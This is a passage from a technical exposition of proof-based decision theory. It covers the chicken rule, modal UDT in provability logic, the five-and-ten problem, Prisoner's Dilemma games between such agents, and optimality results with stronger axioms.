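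The corollary needs a small qualification when there is a highest possible payoff. The proof relies on a universe in which a pays more than y, and no such universe exists if y is the maximum. In the last row of the table, for example, the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent first tries 10 for the first action and 5 for the second. By Theorem 4.5, it gets the best payoff in every universe. If the first action pays 0 or 5, the agent in effect plays chicken with the second, since a recorded 5 would be enough to make it take the second action. If the first action pays 10, the agent takes it and doesn't play chicken with the second, which can't pay more. This exception doesn't arise when the payoffs have no maximum.

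The requirement that the order work in every universe is also essential. In any single universe, an agent that tries the true payoff first for each action chooses correctly, but whoever wrote its lists must already have solved the decision problem.

The corollary covers only agents that record one provable payoff for each action and take the action with the highest recorded payoff, in universes where PA proves every payoff. A universe that contains another agent with an oracle can easily fail the condition on payoffs, because PA can't rule out a "yes" from that agent's oracle.

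The reasoning behind the corollary also applies to some agents outside this class. If PA proves □(A ≠ a) → A ≠ a about an agent, that agent never takes a, even if we raise the payoff for a, as long as PA still proves the conditional. An agent that discards actions it provably won't take has this fault regardless of the order in which it searches. An agent can be free to take a when a is best only if its design prevents PA from proving this conditional, as the chicken rule does.

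### Whether ignorance is too high a price

Benson-Tilsen is unhappy with his own conclusion because an agent that plays chicken seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge by making sure it can't prove what it will do. He doubts whether such an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own source code. He also objects that the rule is hard to extend to agents that use probabilities, where the counterpart of a provably untaken action is an action with probability zero.

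The corollary doesn't remove the first objection, but it shows what anyone who raises it would have to give up. Within this class of agents, when payoffs have no maximum, an agent that doesn't play chicken with some action will miss a better payoff in some universe. One can accept that loss or, as Benson-Tilsen prefers, move to a different kind of agent. He calls his result "some small evidence" that a logically omniscient agent, one with access to every consequence of its beliefs, may have to cripple its self-knowledge. He takes this as a reason to study agents that are uncertain about logic.

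The agent is also less ignorant than the word "sabotage" suggests, since it lacks only a proof of its own choice. Even that ignorance isn't always necessary. In the fourth row of the table, PA proves that the agent takes the ten, and the agent takes it. This is harmless because 10 is the highest possible payoff.

Soares and Fallenstein credit Benson-Tilsen with explaining why an agent that searches from the best outcome downwards chooses well when it reasons about itself. If it took an action because it had found a proof that it doesn't take that action, it would contradict PA. But they object that this is "self-referential trickery", because it works only when the algorithm that evaluates the actions is also the one that takes them. Their example is a program that always returns Low, in an environment that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Suppose we use the same search to find which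 action would have been best for this program. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3". If the search considers Med before High, it reports that Med is the best action. This report doesn't lead to a contradiction, because the program returns Low whatever the search finds.

This objection is stronger than the complaint about self-knowledge if the aim is to define what would have happened under another action. A good definition should also apply to programs that don't play chicken, and the corollary doesn't cover them. This gap matters less if the aim is only to build an agent that chooses well.

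### Would the agent delete the rule?

Benson-Tilsen left the question about self-editing open, and the answer isn't obvious even in the five-and-ten universe. PA proves that Slepnev's agent, which follows Nesov's chicken rule, gets 5 or 10, but it can't prove that the agent takes the ten, because it can't prove that the oracle will answer "no". It does prove that a program that always returns 10 gets 10, and that the agent in the fourth row of the table does too. An agent that rated its possible successors by the lowest payoff PA can't rule out would therefore replace itself with one of these, dropping the chicken rule. This does no harm in the five-and-ten universe, because the successor takes the ten, but a program that always returns 10 might do badly if it later had to act in a universe with different payoffs.

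The closest later work, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), deals with a different kind of agent, one that maximizes expected utility. It examines when such an agent has no incentive to modify itself, and it considers two versions of UDT. One version chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

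The authors find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one computation never has to trust a later version of itself. Their main theorem covers the other version of UDT, which chooses one action at a time without knowing exactly what it will do later. The theorem has the same conclusion but needs more assumptions, including that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation and can't lead to further modifications.

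These theorems don't settle whether a proof-based agent would delete the chicken rule. The agents in them compare expected utilities instead of searching for proofs, and an agent that doesn't strictly prefer to edit itself may still do so when it is indifferent. Deleting the chicken rule is also a larger change than the main theorem allows, since it could alter what the agent does in many situations.

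The main theorem also assumes that the agent rates its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what the best choice was. Demski and colleagues consider this a strong assumption and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An agent that plays chicken in the five-and-ten universe and relies only on PA can't satisfy the corresponding assumption, because it can't prove that its later choice will earn more than five dollars.

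## Modal UDT, which has no explicit chicken rule

An agent that always tries the highest payoff first doesn't need a separate line of code to play chicken. In 2014, Slepnev described such an agent, made of formulas in provability logic, which is a modal logic. Others soon called it modal UDT. A computer can work out exactly what modal UDT does, although no computer could run the agents with oracles.

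### An agent written as a formula of arithmetic

In 2012, a LessWrong contributor called Nisan took a first step by rewriting Slepnev's oracle agent as a formula of PA. A formula doesn't run, but it can define a function. Nisan's formula defines a function A that takes the code of a universe and outputs one of two actions, C or D. Statements about provability replace the questions to the oracle, and the diagonal lemma lets the formula refer to itself. In effect, it defines A by the first of these clauses that applies:

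1. If PA proves A = C, then A = D.
2. If PA proves A = D, then A = C.
3. If PA proves a payoff for C and a lower payoff for D, then A = C.
4. Otherwise, A = D.

Clauses 1 and 2 are the chicken rule for two actions. Nisan worked out exactly when they are triggered. PA proves A = C only if PA is inconsistent, by the same argument as for the first action the oracle agent considers.

For clause 2, suppose PA proves A = D. PA can verify that proof, so it proves that either A = C by clause 2, or clause 1 applies first and PA is inconsistent. Since PA also proves A = D, it must prove its own inconsistency, which means □□⊥ is true. So the agent never plays chicken as long as PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, which is a weaker assumption than soundness.

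Nisan also tested the agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1. The formula takes an index, 0 or 1, for the player's position, so the two players are not the same sentence and PA has to prove that they move alike. Let C be cooperation, and suppose PA proves that the players move alike. Then it proves that cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 0, so both players cooperate by clause 3 unless clause 1 or 2 applies, and those clauses also give both players the same move. PA can therefore prove that if the players provably move alike, they do move alike. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they move alike, and both cooperate.

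Since clause 3 requires a proof for C but not for D, Nisan checked what happens when C means defecting. The players still cooperate.

This agent keeps the chicken rule, and it is no easier to run than the original.

### Provability logic and its fixed points

Provability logic leaves out most of arithmetic. Its standard system, GL, is named after Gödel and Löb. Formulas of GL contain only ⊤ (a true sentence), ⊥ (a false one), letters that stand for sentences, the usual connectives, and the box. The axioms are the propositional tautologies, condition 2 on the box, and the formalized version of Löb's theorem, □(□P → P) → □P. The rules let us infer Q from P and P → Q, and □P from P.

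Robert Solovay proved that these few principles are enough for GL to prove a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence of that form. Unlike PA, GL is decidable, which means that a program can always determine whether GL proves a given formula. This is possible because GL has no quantifiers, so it can't express claims about all numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Solovay's theorem as important because it shows that a decidable logic captures an interesting part of an undecidable theory.

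Barasz and colleagues had already used GL to study FairBot and other programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. It suits self-referential agents because of the fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975:

**Suppose that every occurrence of the letter p in a formula F(p) is inside a box. Then there is a formula H that doesn't contain p, such that GL proves H ↔ F(H).**

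Any two formulas H with this property are provably equivalent, and a program can compute one from F. So if a sentence describes itself only in terms of what is provable about it, we can replace it with an equivalent sentence that isn't about itself at all. Three examples are useful here:

| Self-referential sentence | Fixed point |
|---|---|
| P ↔ □P ("I am provable") | ⊤ |
| P ↔ ¬□P ("I am not provable") | ¬□⊥ |
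| P ↔ □¬P ("My negation is provable") | □⊥ |

The first is Henkin's sentence, and the second is the one Gödel used. To check the third, suppose first that □⊥ is true. Then PA proves everything, including ¬P, so P is true. Conversely, suppose P is true. Then PA proves ¬P, so it also proves □¬P. Since PA proves that □¬P implies P, it proves P as well. PA therefore proves a contradiction, so □⊥ is true.

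The condition about boxes is essential. Every sentence satisfies P ↔ P, and no sentence satisfies P ↔ ¬P.

### Sentences that act

Slepnev introduced modal UDT in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. He began with an agent so simple that it is a single sentence A, whose being true or false represents its two possible actions. There is also a sentence O, which describes the outcome the agent wants. The agent makes A true if PA proves that this would make O true:

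A ↔ □(A → O)

If O is A, then PA proves A → O, so A is true. If O is ¬A, then A → O is equivalent to ¬A, so A ↔ □¬A, which is the third example in the table. A is therefore equivalent to □⊥. PA is consistent, so A is false and O is true. In both cases the agent gets the outcome it wants, even though arithmetic has no causal relations.

Slepnev called this dependence of O on A "logical causality". Demski thought the name was too broad, since it suggests that one could ask about any mathematical counterfactual, such as what would follow if π were 3. The construction covers only the consequences of an agent's actions.

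For more actions and payoffs, Slepnev has the agent collect every provable conditional of the form "if A = a then U = u" and take the action with the highest u. Fallenstein restated this as a search from the best payoff down:

```
A():
    for each possible payoff u, from highest to lowest:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u", return a
    return a default action
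```

Modal UDT doesn't need a provable payoff for every action. When offered the lottery ticket that made Slepnev's 2011 agent fail, it finds no proof of a payoff of 20, moves down the list and takes the five. Demski suggested handling uncertain payoffs by letting u stand for an expected payoff, or for a lower bound on one. But if u had infinitely many possible values, the agent would no longer be a finite formula.

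Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* gives a mechanical recipe for turning the algorithm, which appears to need an oracle, into a formula. With two actions and three possible payoffs, the agent can ask only six questions, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers. For each set, we can run the code by hand to see which action it returns. The formula for an action then lists all the sets of answers that lead to it, with each "yes" written as a box and each "no" as a negated box.

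The universe's formula may mention the agent's action outside a box, because the universe can run the agent. The agent's formula may mention the universe only inside boxes, because if each ran the other, neither would finish. When we substitute the universe's formula into the agent's, every mention of the action is inside a box. The fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the agent's action is well defined.

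### Five-and-ten in both orders

In the five-and-ten universe, the result depends on which action the agent checks first.

Suppose the agent first checks whether PA proves "if A = 10 then U = 10". PA proves this from the universe's code, so the agent stops searching and takes the ten. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves A = 10. It therefore proves A ≠ 5 and every statement of the form "if A = 5 then U = u", including the spurious "if A = 5 then U = 10". This does no harm, because the agent is already getting the highest payoff.

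An agent with an explicit chicken rule could never have such a proof about its own choice.

Now suppose that it checks the five first. Its first question is whether PA proves "if A = 5 then U = 10". By the universe's code, taking the five yields 5, so this conditional can hold only if the agent doesn't take the five. The question therefore amounts to whether PA proves A ≠ 5. If the answer is "yes", the agent takes the five. If it is "no", the next question is about the ten, and the agent takes the ten. So PA proves

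A = 5 ↔ □(A ≠ 5),

which has the form P ↔ □¬P. Its fixed point is □⊥, so PA proves

A = 5 ↔ □⊥.

The agent takes the five only if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the agent takes the ten, but PA can't prove that it does, since PA would then prove its own consistency. The agent is provably equivalent to the program D from the first section, so here too PA can't prove a spurious payoff for the five.

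The agent in *Embedded Agency* that takes the five differs from this one by a single negation. For that agent, PA proves A = 5 ↔ □(A = 5), whose fixed point is ⊤.

### Why the search order is enough

The first question in the second case is the chicken rule's check, and the agent responds as the rule requires. More generally, suppose PA proves A ≠ a for some action a. Then PA also proves that a leads to each possible payoff, including the highest, so on its first pass through the actions the agent returns some action, which may not be a. PA has proved that the returned action leads to the highest payoff, and PA is sound, so the agent gets that payoff.

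So either the agent gets the highest possible payoff, or PA never proves that the agent avoids any particular action. In the second case there are no spurious payoffs, just as with the explicit chicken rule.

Slepnev originally wrote that the spurious conditionals were unprovable. In the comments, Fallenstein gave a counterexample in which the agent checks the ten first, and proposed the either-or statement instead. orthonormal summed up the improvement by saying that only the "malignant" spurious counterfactuals must be ruled out.

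### Working out the answer by computer

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that determines how two agents defined in GL play against each other. Fallenstein and Soares extended it to modal UDT. Such programs can use a method from the semantics of modal logic instead of searching for proofs.

The method evaluates the formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □P counts as true if P is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □P is true there, including □⊥, just as in the nonstandard model M from the first section. As we go up the levels, the value of any formula without letters eventually stops changing, and the formula is true of the ordinary numbers exactly when its final value is true. PA proves the formula exactly when it is true at every level.

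The table shows which bill several agents take at each level.

| Agent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that proves it should take the five | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Modal UDT, five checked first | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Modal UDT, ten checked first | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Modal UDT, ten checked first, with 20 added to the possible payoffs | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

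In the second row, the answer to every question is "yes" at level 0, so the agent takes the first action it checks, the five. At level 1, the answer to "does PA prove A ≠ 5?" is "no", because the agent took the five at level 0. It then takes the ten at this and every higher level.

In the last row, the list of payoffs includes 20, which the universe never pays. The agent's first two questions then amount to whether PA proves A ≠ 10 and whether PA proves A ≠ 5, so it now plays chicken with both actions. It still takes the ten, but PA can no longer prove that it does. At level 1 the agent takes the five, because PA is consistent there but proves its own inconsistency. Nisan's second clause would apply under the same condition.

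### Whether the chicken rule is still needed

Slepnev commented under his post that the chicken rule "is gone now" and that he couldn't remember why they had needed it. Fallenstein pointed out that the agent from 2011 looks for only one payoff for each action. If it finds a spurious payoff of 0 for taking the ten, it never considers the genuine payoff of 10. Modal UDT considers every provable payoff, so a low spurious payoff can't stop it from finding a higher genuine one. Fallenstein had learned from Will Sawin that an agent could play chicken implicitly like this, and thought that Sawin had credited the idea to Slepnev.

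Demski disagreed that modal UDT had dropped the chicken rule, arguing that its search order is a version of the rule. If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can prove arbitrarily good results for that action, and so will want to take it.

In 2018, Slepnev again said that the rule had turned out to be unnecessary. He is right if the rule is a line of code, because modal UDT works without that line. But the calculation for the agent that checks the five first supports Demski. The argument that this agent takes the ten works only because a proof of A ≠ 5 would make it take the five.

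The explicit rule stops PA from proving that the agent won't take a particular action, whereas the implicit one allows such proofs when the agent gets the highest payoff. This difference matters for another use of the rule that Demski described. Evidential decision theory rates an action by the expected payoff given that the agent takes it. If the agent has proved that it won't take an action, that action has probability zero and the expected payoff is undefined. The explicit rule prevents such proofs. Modal UDT's search order doesn't help here, because an agent that computes expected payoffs doesn't search through payoffs from the top.

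### Problems that punish one particular agent

Modal UDT solves the five-and-ten problem in either order, but no agent does best on every fair (or "extensional") problem, in which only the agent's action affects the payoff. The LessWrong contributor drnickbone gave an informal argument for this limit, and Fallenstein later turned it into a proof in GL. A problem is provably extensional if GL proves that it is fair.

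An "evil" problem for a given agent pays 5 to anyone who takes the same action as that agent takes in this very problem, and 10 to anyone who takes a different one. The fixed-point theorem makes this self-reference possible. The given agent always gets 5. The problem is still extensional, because the payoff depends only on the action taken.

In the evil problem for modal UDT, the agent has two actions and checks them in the order 1, 2. At level 0, it takes action 1. At level 1, it can't show that action 1 yields 10, but "if A = 2 then U = 10" is true at level 0 because the agent didn't take action 2 there. It therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. From level 2 on, neither action provably yields 10, so the agent settles for 5 and takes action 1, while a program that always returns 2 gets 10.

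One commenter thought that this kind of problem showed little about the quality of the losing agent. A rival that finds the winning action by reasoning has to work out what the loser does, so it has to reason for longer, and an agent with more time would be expected to do better. The program that always returns 2 does no reasoning, but whoever chose it had to know what modal UDT would do.

Fallenstein later raised a different doubt, that the evil problem looks unfair to modal UDT only if we ask what would happen if another program took its place. If modal UDT itself returned a different action, the problem's copy of it would too, and the payoff would still be 5.

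### Optimality with stronger axioms

Modal UDT gets 5 in its evil problem because PA can't prove which action it takes there. A stronger theory can. Fallenstein proved that, for provably extensional problems, stronger axioms are all that the agent lacks:

**For every provably extensional problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best payoff available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom.**

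The agent can still be expressed in GL, because PA with the axiom φ proves P exactly when PA proves φ → P. We can therefore replace each □P in its formula with □(φ → P).

For the proof, let φ state the true payoff of every action, and let u be the highest of these. The strengthened theory proves that the best action yields u, so the agent finds a proof by the time it reaches u. If it stopped sooner, at a higher payoff, it would take an action that provably leads to that payoff. Since the theory is sound, the agent would then get more than u, which no agent can do in this problem.

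This version of the theorem is weak because supplying φ amounts to writing down the solution. Paul Christiano suggested a stronger result, which Fallenstein proved in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. Under this result, modal UDT with the strengthened theory does at least as well as any rival agent definable in GL, provided the theory proves what the rival does in the problem and what payoff it gets.

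Fallenstein and Herreshoff then found that the extra axiom doesn't have to mention the problem or any rival. Here □ⁿ⊥ means ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. The axiom ¬□⊥ states that PA is consistent, ¬□□⊥ states that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency, and so on. All of these are true if PA is sound. □ⁿ⊥ is true only at levels below n, so the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ makes the agent ignore those levels. The truth value of every formula without letters stops changing from some level on, so with a large enough n, the theory determines all the payoffs. The mathematical fact behind this was folklore among the researchers until one of them found it in a book by George Boolos. Fallenstein also checked that the optimality result should hold for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

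In the evil problem for ordinary modal UDT, n = 2 is enough. The agent using PA with the axiom ¬□□⊥ ignores levels 0 and 1, where the ordinary agent's choice changes. At all higher levels the ordinary agent takes action 1, so the stronger theory proves that action 2 yields 10. The stronger agent takes action 2 and gets 10.

But the stronger agent also has an evil problem, as does the version for every other n. The theorem therefore lets the designer choose n after seeing the problem, rather than providing one agent that is best in all provably extensional problems. As with the bound on proof length in Nesov's finite version of the chicken rule, a value larger than necessary doesn't harm the agent's choice, but no single value is sufficient for every problem.

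### Universes that depend on what is provable

The theorem also requires the outcome to depend on the agent's action, not on what PA proves about that action. Patrick LaVictoire showed why this requirement is important with two very small universes, in which the actions are a and b and the outcomes are good and bad.

- In the first universe, the outcome is good if PA proves that the agent takes a, and bad otherwise.
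- In the second, it is good if PA proves that the agent takes b, and bad otherwise.

A program that always returns a gets the good outcome in the first universe, and one that always returns b gets it in the second. LaVictoire proved that no agent defined in GL gets the good outcome in both.

Such an agent learns about the universe only by checking what PA proves. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every statement, so every check succeeds in both universes and the agent takes the same action in both. PA can prove this. Now suppose the agent got the good outcome in both universes. PA would then prove that the agent takes a in the first and b in the second. Because these actions differ, PA would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can do that only if it is inconsistent.

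Modal UDT succeeds in the first universe if it checks a first. In the second universe, it ends up taking b, the right action. But it takes a at level 0, so PA can't prove that it takes b, and the outcome is bad.

Stronger axioms don't help, because the proof applies to any agent defined in GL. An ordinary program could do well in both universes by comparing the universe's text with two stored copies and returning a or b depending on which one matches, since PA can verify that kind of calculation. The obstacle concerns agents that have access to their universe only through proofs, which includes every modal decision theory.

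A predictor that relies on proofs causes similar trouble in Newcomb's problem. Fallenstein and Soares used their program to examine a version in which the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box only if PA proves that the agent will take just that box. In the program's output, modal UDT takes its default action, whichever action the designer chose as the default. They had earlier derived a different answer on a whiteboard. On rechecking that proof, they found a mistake, and the corrected proof gave the same result as the program.

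If the agent checks one-boxing first, it takes one box at level 0, both boxes at levels 1 and 2, and one box at level 3. From level 4 on, the answer to all its questions is "no", so it falls back on the default. Because it takes both boxes at some levels, PA can't prove that it takes one, and the predictor leaves the $1,000,000 box empty. The agent therefore gets nothing if its default is to take one box and $1,000 if its default is to take both, while a program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000.

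Even a small change to the five-and-ten problem can introduce this kind of dependence on provability, as Fallenstein found in a later example.

### Later judgements

In a survey of the work up to March 2015, LaVictoire wrote that modal UDT was neither a perfect version of the philosophical idea of UDT nor optimal when the universe uses proofs to predict the agent. He still considered it very fruitful to study. He had been unhappy with the name "modal UDT" because in his two universes the agent doesn't do what an updateless agent intuitively should, but he accepted that the name had stuck.

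By 2018, Slepnev regarded modal UDT as "a local peak in the space of ideas". He was glad to have come up with it but didn't expect it to lead further. He wrote that our world looks less like a modal formula than like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to simple local rules, and that a decision theory has to cope with worlds of that kind. He said this was why researchers had turned to logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time.

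When a reader asked about two such agents competing in the same world, Slepnev replied that he expected each to be unpredictable to the other, so neither would find enough provable consequences to choose an action. He said modal UDT was for a single player, and he thought people should give up hoping that a theory of single-player decisions would produce game theory "for free".

One researcher who had studied contests between agents defined in GL came to a similar view. The researcher thought the evidence was against these agents having any deeply useful kind of optimality, and that logical inductors could do things that provability logic could not. The researcher still considered the contests a good way to illustrate a few basic concepts in decision theory, but no longer an essential part of MIRI's research.

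## Two problems on which chicken-playing agents misjudge their options

An agent that plays chicken takes the ten in the five-and-ten universe, whether it follows an explicit rule or relies on its search order. Such agents go wrong in two later examples. Karl, a LessWrong contributor, described a game in March 2013 that two identical agents play well but two nearly identical agents can't finish. Fallenstein then found a variant of the five-and-ten problem in which the agent turns down ten dollars because it has proved that taking them would yield nothing. In both examples, the error comes from how the agent evaluates actions it doesn't take.

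### Judging an action by models of PA

By the completeness theorem, PA proves "if A = a then U = u" exactly when U = u in every model of PA in which A = a. So an agent that asks an oracle about this conditional is in effect asking whether U = u in all the models where it takes a. Fallenstein calls these models "impossible possible worlds". PA can't rule them out, even if the agent never actually takes a.

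The standard model is one of the models in which the agent takes its actual action, so the agent gets the payoff it proved for that action. Every model in which it takes a different action is nonstandard, and the chicken rule guarantees that such models exist for each alternative.

In the five-and-ten universe, Slepnev's oracle agent takes the five only in models that contain a "proof" that A ≠ 5, which triggers the chicken rule. The agent therefore judges the five by what would happen if it took the five because PA had proved that it wouldn't.

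This strange reason does no harm in the original universe, where taking the five yields 5 regardless of why the agent takes it. It can do harm when something else in the universe, such as another agent or the rule that sets the payoffs, also depends on what PA proves.

One reader on LessWrong doubted that ordinary logic applies to impossible worlds. A proof by contradiction rejects an assumption because it leads to an absurdity, but one would expect absurdities in an impossible world. Someone pointed out in reply that when the agent has a provability oracle, its theory is too weak to refute these worlds, so they have models. Ordinary logic is valid in those models, and the two examples go wrong because of what happens inside the models.

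### Two agents that check their actions in different orders

Slepnev's agent goes through its actions one at a time and checks whether PA proves that it doesn't take each one. His post doesn't specify the order, but Karl found a game in which the order matters, after first thinking that it obviously couldn't. Others had also thought it didn't matter. In the comments under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, someone asked what the agent would return if its theory proved both A ≠ 1 and A ≠ 2, and was told that the order doesn't matter because this can happen only if the theory is unsound. Slepnev made a similar assumption in a comment on Nisan's *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012), where he wrote that swapping the two actions shouldn't affect anything except the chicken stage.

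The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Agent A first checks whether PA proves that A doesn't defect, and then whether PA proves that A doesn't cooperate. Agent B runs the same two checks on itself in the opposite order. The agents are otherwise identical. Let U be A's payoff and V be B's.

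If either agent plays a copy of itself, PA proves that both players make the same move, and they cooperate. To see what happens when A plays B, take a model M of PA in which PA is inconsistent. Every sentence is "provable" in M, so each agent gets a "yes" to its first question. In M, therefore, A defects and B cooperates, which gives U = 5 and V = 0. Everything PA proves holds in M, so PA can't prove that A gets any payoff other than 5 if it defects, or that B gets any payoff other than 0 if it cooperates.

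PA is sound, so neither agent plays chicken in the actual game. Each therefore either finds payoffs for both of its actions or breaks down.

Suppose A finds both payoffs. It has found 5 for defecting and at most 3 for cooperating, so it defects. Since PA is sound, A really gets 5, so B cooperates. But B can't have chosen to cooperate, because the only payoff it could have found for cooperating is 0, and defecting always yields more. This is a contradiction, so A breaks down.

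The agents differ only in the order in which they ask two questions, and in the actual game the answer to both is "no". The order matters because it determines what the agents do in M, and that limits what PA can prove about them.

A lemma in the comments under Slepnev's post had come close to this problem. According to the lemma, if one player plays chicken with the first action it checks, then PA is inconsistent, so all the players play chicken. PA can prove this too. But the lemma doesn't imply that they all play chicken with the same action, and in M, A plays chicken by defecting and B by cooperating.

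### The game level by level

We can also analyze the game using the method for computing what modal agents do, which counts a sentence as provable at a given level if it is true at every lower level. This shows that B fails too.

| Level | A | B | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and above | breaks down | breaks down | none | none |

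At level 0, everything is provable, as in M. Because A defected at level 0, it gets a "no" to its first question at level 1. It gets a "yes" to its second, so it cooperates. B does the reverse, cooperating at level 0 and defecting at level 1. By level 2, each agent has taken both actions at lower levels, so neither plays chicken and both compare payoffs. Defecting yielded 5 there and cooperating yielded 0, so both defect, and each gets 1. From level 3 on, defecting has yielded 5 at one lower level and 1 at another. Neither agent can find a single payoff for it, so both break down.

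Cooperating does have a provable payoff. Each agent cooperates at only one level and gets 0 there, so PA proves that each agent gets 0 if it cooperates. If an agent faced an exact copy of itself, PA would prove that it gets 3 if it cooperates.

Modal UDT has no instruction that can fail, but it doesn't do much better. Two identical modal UDT agents would cooperate, but two that check the actions in these two orders go through all four combinations of moves at levels 0 to 3. From level 4 on, PA proves no payoff for any action, and both agents take their default actions.

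A stronger theory doesn't help in Karl's game. If both of Slepnev's agents use PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, they ignore level 0, but at level 1 their new theory is inconsistent. The same sequence then starts one level later and ends the same way.

### Slepnev's reply and two attempted repairs

Slepnev replied that he had claimed his result only for the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the agents are identical. He had already said so in the comments under his original post, adding that he had no good solution for other cases. He also questioned whether an agent should cooperate with a version of itself with an innocent-looking modification if it can't prove that the other won't exploit it. One could design families of agents that cooperate with each other, but would have to decide how different the members could be. He considered UDT essentially a single-player theory,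 because it looks for perfect logical correlates of the agent in the world. He thought multiplayer problems probably need some big new insight.

This answers the suggestion that his theorem was wrong. It doesn't make A's behaviour any more reasonable, since A reaches no decision at all, rather than deciding to protect itself by defecting.

Slepnev mentioned that some people saw FairBot's kind of cooperation, which relies on Löb's theorem, as a promising alternative, though he thought it had problems too. FairBot does handle the difference that makes Karl's agents fail. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so two FairBots both cooperate at level 0, where everything is provable, and therefore at every higher level, regardless of the order in which they search for proofs.

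One commenter hoped to repair the agent by removing the chicken step and using a stronger oracle. For a machine that can keep revising its output, this oracle returns the output the machine eventually settles on. With it, an agent could look through all theorems of the form "if A = a then U ≥ u" and take the action with the highest u, or return an error if there is no highest u. The agent wouldn't need a finite list of actions.

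Karl showed that this agent always returns an error. Suppose PA proves that it does. PA then proves A ≠ a for every action a, so it proves "if A = a then U ≥ u" for every u. There is no highest u, so the agent returns an error. PA can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent returns an error, and the agent does so.

The commenter accepted this and said they saw no way to fix the agent without something equivalent to playing chicken. They then suggested that, instead of checking its actions one at a time, the agent could go through the theorems of PA and return a as soon as it finds a theorem of the form A ≠ a, for any action a. Karl answered that two agents might go through the theorems in different orders. The agents would be safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma if PA could prove that, whenever such theorems exist, both agents first find one about the same action.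 Otherwise, there is a model of PA in which they make different moves, and the original difficulty returns.

Karl's general point was that PA always has a model in which every sentence is provable, and that the agent's behaviour always depends on what happens in that model, because PA can't prove anything false in it.

### A five-and-ten problem that depends on proofs

Fallenstein's example needs only one agent. The five always pays 5. The ten pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, in which case it pays 0. (Fallenstein ranks the outcomes without giving amounts, and these amounts preserve the ranking.) In symbols:

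- U = 10 ↔ A = 10 ∧ ¬□(A ≠ 10)
- U = 5 ↔ A = 5
- U = 0 ↔ A = 10 ∧ □(A ≠ 10)

No agent actually gets the payoff of 0. If an agent takes the ten, A ≠ 10 is false, so PA doesn't prove it. Every agent that takes the ten therefore gets 10, and every agent that takes the five gets 5, as in the original problem.

PA can't prove this, however. For a program that always returns 10, "PA proves A ≠ 10" is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". The program does get the ten dollars, but to prove that, PA would have to prove its own consistency.

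### Why modal UDT takes the five

Modal UDT looks for an action that provably pays 10, then for one that provably pays 5, and then for one that provably pays 0. Suppose that it checks the ten before the five at each payoff, as in Fallenstein's version. Let R be the sentence "if A = 10, then □(A ≠ 10)", which states that the agent takes the ten only if PA proves that it doesn't. PA proves each of these lines:

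1. If □R, then PA proves "if A = 10 then U = 0", because the universe pays 0 when A = 10 and □(A ≠ 10).
2. PA proves "if A = 5 then U = 5", from the universe's code.
3. If A = 10, then PA proves either "if A = 10 then U = 10" or "if A = 10 then U = 5". Otherwise the agent would have reached the proof in line 2 and taken the five.
4. If □R and A = 10, then □(A ≠ 10), because by lines 1 and 3 PA proves two different payoffs for the ten.
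5. □R → R, which restates line 4.
6. R, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

If the agent took the ten, then by R, PA would prove the false statement A ≠ 10. PA is sound, so the agent takes the five and gets 5, whereas a program that always returns 10 would get 10.

R also gives a proof of "if A = 10 then U = 0". In every model of PA where the agent takes the ten, it does so because of a "proof" that it won't, and U = 0 because of the same "proof". The agent's estimate of the ten is therefore correct in all the worlds it considers, and nothing it observes after taking the five will contradict that estimate.

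An explicit chicken rule doesn't prevent the mistake. Slepnev's agent has one, but it also finds a payoff of 0 for taking the ten and 5 for taking the five, so it takes the five.

### Whether a stronger theory helps

In the evil problem, ordinary modal UDT gets the lower payoff, while a version that searches for proofs in a stronger theory gets the higher one. Using a stronger theory can also work here, but whether it does depends on which action the agent checks first.

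Let T be PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. Suppose the agent searches for proofs in T, while the payoff for the ten still depends on what PA proves. The agent checks the ten first, so its first question is whether T proves the sentence G, "if A = 10 then U = 10". T proves each of these lines:

1. If T proves G, then A = 10, because the agent acts on a "yes" to its first question.
2. If T proves G, then PA proves A = 10, because PA can check the proof in T and follow the agent's code.
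3. If T proves G, then PA doesn't prove A ≠ 10. Otherwise PA would be inconsistent, contrary to T's extra axiom.
4. If T proves G, then U = 10, from lines 1 and 3, and so G is true.
5. G, from line 4 by Löb's theorem, which holds for T as well as for PA.

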